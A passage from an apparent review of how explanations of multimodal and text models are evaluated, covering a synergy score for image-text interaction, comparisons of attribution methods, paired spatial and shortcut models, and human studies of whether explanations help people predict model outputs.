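The *synergy score* averages each formula over values of k from 0 to 1 and takes the mean of the two results.

Suppose the model gives the answer probability 1 on the full input, and the top-ranked features include everything the model relies on. If the model needs both the image and the text, removing the top features from either one lowers the probability to 0, and the deletion formula gives 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1. If either one is enough, the probability falls to 0 only when both sets of features are removed, and the formula gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1.

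The negative result is a problem for using the score to measure faithfulness. Take an image of four patches and a question of four words, with one decisive patch and one decisive word. With k rising in steps of a quarter, the synergy scores are:

| Model | Decisive patch and word ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Needs either | −0.8 | −0.2 |

For the redundant model, the explanation that ranks the decisive features last gets the better synergy score. A faithful explanation should rank them first, because each is sufficient for the answer and the other six features have no effect. The separate removal tests don't reverse the order, but they fail to distinguish good explanations of this model from bad ones.

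The score is therefore suitable for finding features that work only in combination, but not for testing faithfulness in general. Comparing absolute values for each question would fix this example, because the correct ranking has the larger absolute value in both rows. The sign would then show whether the model needed both inputs or could use either one alone.

Ky and colleagues checked the score against the *Shapley Interaction Index*, which averages an interaction over many combinations of the other features. On 200 examples the rank correlation was 0.92, and the synergy score took 11 seconds per example, compared with 281 for the index. To make the index computable, they merged the features into eight groups, two of which were the same top-ranked patches and words that the synergy score uses. The check shows that the score approximates the index well, but not that either one measures faithfulness.

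### Which methods find synergy?

The table gives the average synergy score over all models and datasets. The last column comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between models, datasets and individual questions.

| Method | Average score | Standard deviation | Advantage over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.13 | 0.029 |
| Attention rollout | 0.101 | 0.14 | 0.028 |
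| Rollout weighted by gradients | 0.099 | 0.13 | 0.026 |
| Gradient times input | 0.090 | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.089 | 0.12 | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| TAM | 0.081 | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| Random ranking | 0.073 | 0.10 | 0 |

The three attention-based methods perform best, while LLaVA-CAM and TAM, both designed for vision-language models, barely beat a random ranking. With thousands of questions, the differences are statistically clear, but they are small compared with the variation between questions, so the averages are little help in predicting which method will do best on a particular image.

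The random ranking scores well above 0 partly because the last step removes everything, whatever the order. The choice of model affects the score more than the choice of method. On MMStar, a random ranking for InternVL scored 0.172, while the best explanation of Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.079. Synergy scores therefore can't be used to compare explanations of different models, even when the modalities, questions and formula are the same.

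The ranking of the methods also changes with the dataset. Gradient-weighted rollout has the largest advantage on MMStar (0.041) and CVBench (0.040), but on RePOPE its advantage of 0.013 is smaller than Grad-CAM's 0.016. Plain rollout ranks second overall, which is surprising given its poor results on film reviews in tests by You and colleagues.

Ky and colleagues suspect that the specialised methods act like object detectors and highlight whatever stands out. For a question about how many scarves a picture showed, LLaVA-CAM and TAM highlighted a bright red mat on the ground. Their explanation is plausible, but the synergy score can't confirm it because a poor word ranking also lowers the score. TAM's word ranking, for example, scored −0.454 on LLaVA-1.5 with RePOPE.

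Some settings may also have affected the order. Integrated Gradients used only five steps, and its path started from a black image, whereas the test replaced patches with blurred ones. AttnLRP ran without a rule that its developers recommend for image layers, because the rule caused numerical errors.

### Two models with the same design and different reasoning

Two models with a known difference allow a stricter test. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *GridVQA-X*, using grids of coloured shapes and questions such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" They trained two networks with the same architecture on different grids. In the grids for the *spatial model*, some red squares were on the wrong side of the circle, so the network had to learn what "left of" means. In the grids for the *shortcut model*, every red square was on the correct side, so counting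 all the red squares always gave the right answer.

The training worked as intended. The shortcut model got every answer right on its own kind of grid but only 49% on the other kind. There, it still correctly answered every question about whether a coloured shape was present or how many there were, because position doesn't matter for those questions. On sparse grids, it correctly answered only 8% of counting questions that specified colour and shape and involved two reference objects.

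Belsare and colleagues then applied three methods that produce maps and measured the share of each map's weight that fell on the correct red squares and the blue circle. For MultiViz, the share was about 0.44 for both models. For MultiSHAP, which scores interactions between patches and words, it was 0.616 for the spatial model and 0.689 for the shortcut model. DIME spread its weight so widely that some of it fell on those objects whichever model it explained. They conclude that widely used methods don't distinguish spatial reasoning from the shortcut.

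Using paired models is a strong design, but this measure is a poor way to tell them apart. In the detailed results, each model's explanations are computed on its own kind of grid. A perfectly faithful map of the shortcut model would highlight all the red squares and ignore the circle. All those squares count as correct on the shortcut model's grids, so the map would score 1. MultiSHAP's higher score for the shortcut model is therefore not evidence of a fault. MultiViz failed more clearly. Its highlighted areas overlapped with the correct objects by less than 10%, so it barely located them.

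For the spatial model, MultiSHAP also highlighted red squares on the wrong side of the circle. Belsare and colleagues treat this as unfaithful because those squares don't affect the correct answer. Removing one leaves the answer unchanged, but moving it to the other side of the circle would change the count. Whether the explanation should highlight these squares depends on whether it is meant to describe the effect of removing them or of moving them.

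Two other methods, EMAP and InterSHAP, give a single number for how much a model relies on the interaction between image and text. EMAP attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interaction. The shortcut does need both inputs, since the question specifies which shape to count and the image shows how many there are. A high score is therefore correct for that model, although Belsare and colleagues call it a hallucination. The score doesn't show that the model understands "left of".

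Belsare and colleagues also expected the spatial model's scores to rise as questions mentioned more reference objects. From one reference object to three, the EMAP score fell from 0.821 to 0.673 and the InterSHAP score fell from 0.921 to 0.629. It isn't clear that the scores should rise, because a question with one reference object already requires both the image and the text, and a second object mostly adds comparisons between positions within the image.

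An intervention would distinguish the two models more directly. Moving the blue circle to the other side of the grid should change the spatial model's count but not the shortcut model's.

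## Do explanations help people equally with images, text and tables?

Human performance is another possible common measure. Whatever a model reads, researchers can ask whether people predict its output better after seeing explanations.

Few studies have asked people about more than one modality. The most recent one to cover all three, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), showed 128 people seven charts and heat maps: five about tables, one about a text and one about a photograph of a circuit board. Participants saw each one once alone and once with an explanation written by a language model. They rated the statement "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5, but didn't have to predict anything. The written explanations raised the average rating by 0.35, and ratings rose in all seven cases.

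The ratings, averaged over both versions, were 4.26 for the text, 3.63 for the photograph and between 3.32 and 3.90 for the tables. We can conclude little about modality from this, because the table charts differ among themselves almost as much as the text differs from the photograph. It is also unclear whether people who felt they understood a model actually did.

### How a simulation test works

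In a *forward simulation* test, people study some inputs and the model's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predict its outputs for new inputs. In a *counterfactual simulation* test, they see one input and its output, and then predict the model's output for an edited version of that input. The gain from explanations is people's accuracy with them minus their accuracy without them.

Participants have to predict the model's answer, whether it is right or wrong. Someone may identify a bird correctly but fail to predict that the model will get it wrong, so *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of bird photographs, counts correct identifications and correct predictions separately. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) is less careful. It used beer reviews and news articles on which the models were 80% to 90% accurate, so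 a participant who ignored the explanations and always gave the true label would have matched the model 80% to 90% of the time.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict a model's outputs and chose examples so that the model was wrong on half of them. Someone who always gave the true label would therefore score 50%. In their forward test, they also explained different inputs from the ones they tested people on, because an explanation can reveal the model's output. A LIME explanation, for example, includes the predicted probability.

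Even these precautions don't completely remove the influence of prior knowledge. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) ran simulation tests on text with language models in place of people. Given only a description of the task and the class names, with no examples or explanations, the language models matched the classifier's output more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Since the classifier was wrong on half the inputs, the language models must have predicted at least 40% of its errors. Explanations improved these predictions only slightly. When Poché and colleagues hid the class names, an explanation that only revealed them worked best.

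### Film reviews and income records

Hase and Bansal asked 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of two models, and collected 2,166 predictions. One model labelled sentences from film reviews positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Without explanations, the students predicted the text model's output correctly 62.7% of the time and the table model's output 70.7% of the time.

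One group saw explanations from LIME. Another saw explanations from Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction. A third saw explanations from a model that shows a similar training example (a *prototype*), and a fourth from a method that edits the input step by step until the prediction flips. A fifth group saw all four combined. The table gives the gains in percentage points, with 95% margins of error, for both kinds of simulation test together.

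| Explanation | Film reviews | Income table |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Step-by-step edits | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All combined | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on tabular data gave an improvement whose margin of error excludes zero. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by kind of test instead, prototypes also helped reliably with edited inputs (by 9.5 points), but not with new ones.

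The experiment doesn't establish that LIME's effect differs between tables and text. Its gains differ by 10.3 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points if the two estimates are independent. The 11.3-point gain with tables is also somewhat uncertain, because if there were no real effects, ten comparisons would still produce at least one result this strong about 13% of the time. The students also always took the test without explanations first, so practice may account for part of any gain.

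One of the film-review examples shows how LIME can fail on text. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Changing the sentence to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events" flipped the prediction to negative. LIME had given tiny weights to the words that changed, so its explanation gave no sign that the prediction would flip. Only 7 of 13 answers were right after people saw explanations from the various methods.

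### Huskies, leaves, foxes and birds

The largest of these studies on images is *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). Its 1,150 participants, recruited online, each did one of three tasks. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it told apart two families of leaves that non-experts can't distinguish by shape. The third used two kinds of fox that an ImageNet network often confused.

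In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without seeing explanations. Different people saw different explanations, which avoids the practice effect. The table gives their average accuracy over the three rounds.

| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
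| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM was the best of six methods on the huskies, and its gain there was statistically reliable. The plain gradient helped reliably on the leaves but not on the huskies. No method helped on the foxes. Even among image tasks, the gain from Grad-CAM ranges from 21 points to below zero.

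Colin and colleagues explain this by saying that a saliency map shows where to look but not what to look for. A highlighted patch of snow is easy to interpret, but a highlighted ear is little use if both kinds of fox have similar ears. They measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps were less useful when the regions were more similar. This explanation seems plausible to me for the foxes, although it is based on only three tasks. Deletion scores, by contrast, didn't predict which maps would help.

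Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, also found no benefit from heat maps, this time with bird photographs. They divided 180 people into nine groups, one of which saw no explanations. Despite the title, no group saw attention weights. The five methods the paper calls "attention" were Grad-CAM, its predecessor CAM, LIME, relevance propagation and SmoothGrad. Participants predicted which images the network would classify correctly, and none of the five methods made them significantly better at this than seeing no explanation.

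People who saw TCAV scores did better than those who saw heat maps. TCAV gets its concept directions from a linear probe, so this is some evidence that a probe-based explanation can help people predict what a model will do. People who saw counterfactual explanations, which show how a picture would have to change to get a different label, also did better. Akula and Zhu report these comparisons without the participants' scores, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

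### Eleven points on a table and ten on leaves

Even if we accept all the gains at face value, they are measured differently. Hase and Bansal report the change in accuracy in percentage points, while Colin and colleagues divide accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them. A third option is to report the share of errors that the explanations removed.

| Explanation and task | Without | With | Points | Ratio | Share of errors removed |
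|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, income table | 70.7% | 82.0% | 11.3 | 1.16 | 38% |
| Plain gradient, leaves | 75.2% | 84.8% | 9.6 | 1.13 | 39% |
| Grad-CAM, huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 82.5% | 20.9 | 1.34 | 54% |
| LIME, film reviews | 62.7% | 63.7% | 1.0 | 1.02 | 3% |

LIME on the table does better than the plain gradient on the leaves by the first two measures and slightly worse by the third. The choice of measure matters because people start from different levels on the two tasks.

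People also bring different knowledge to each kind of data. Most people can recognise a wolf at a glance, so the husky task is partly about learning to ignore the animal and look at the snow. Readers of a film review already have a view of what "bittersweet" means, which the model may not share. A table column may mean nothing to them. Truss and colleagues kept the column names from their original sources and warn that participants might not have understood all of them. An explanation may therefore correct a wrong expectation in one case and supply a missing one in another. The studies also used different participants, with Hase and Bansal testing trained students in person and Colin and colleagues testing members of the public online.

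In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the influence of prior knowledge altogether. They showed 200 people curves with unlabelled axes. To each curve they had added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heat map marked where to look, but not whether the added feature was a peak or a valley. They used no trained model, so they knew the correct explanation and could shift the heat map away from it by a chosen amount.

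| Overlap between heat map and true location | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing gives a score of 50%, so a heat map that was 70% right was almost useless, and making it less accurate made little difference. Even with perfect heat maps, some people did very well while others stayed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could correctly describe the pattern that separated the classes.

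We can't treat these figures as a baseline for how much heat maps help people without prior knowledge, because finding a peak in a curve is its own skill and nobody took the test without a heat map. But the result suggests that prior knowledge could make poor explanations look better than they are. People can often guess what a misplaced heat map on a photograph was meant to highlight, and they couldn't do that here.

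### Predicting a model and trusting it

Explanations can raise people's trust without improving their predictions. In Hase and Bansal's study, students rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated explanations higher for tables than for text. Combined explanations were among the highest rated, scoring 5.1 for tables, but there they improved the accuracy of students' predictions by only 0.3 percentage points. Ratings also didn't reliably predict who would answer correctly. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings were related to their accuracy only when the heat maps were fully correct, and users of a real system usually can't check whether they are.

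Truss and colleagues' written explanations raised trust in the predictions by 0.26 points out of 5. Some of this increase may come from promotion of the system, because they instructed the language model to mention any improvements in accuracy. In the text about the circuit board, participants read that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do with the next board.

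The form of an explanation can matter even when the input stays the same. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) gave 85 healthcare practitioners AI advice on chest X-rays. Written explanations made them rely on the advice too much, and adding saliency maps reduced this over-reliance.

Studies of probe-like displays have mostly involved chatbots. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, had 80 people write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Some of them then saw a chart of traits such as empathy and flattery. The traits were measured in the model's hidden representation along differences between averages, which are closely related to a probe's direction. This group rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and ended with more trust in the chatbot than the others (5.60 against 5.13). The effect on trust is uncertain, because the change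 in trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

The chart didn't make people feel more able to anticipate unintended behaviour. It is unknown whether the chart improved their predictions, because they predicted the traits only before seeing it. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people who saw a display of the model's activations predicted its behaviour more accurately, especially when the display covered several turns of the conversation. Only the group without a display became significantly more confident.

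In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 19 people saw a dashboard of what linear probes had read from a chatbot about their age, gender, education and social class. Ten of them linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the dashboard described them correctly. But the dashboard showed one man as female, and he found that the chatbot was suggesting dresses. The probe had his gender wrong but correctly showed that the model was treating him as a woman.
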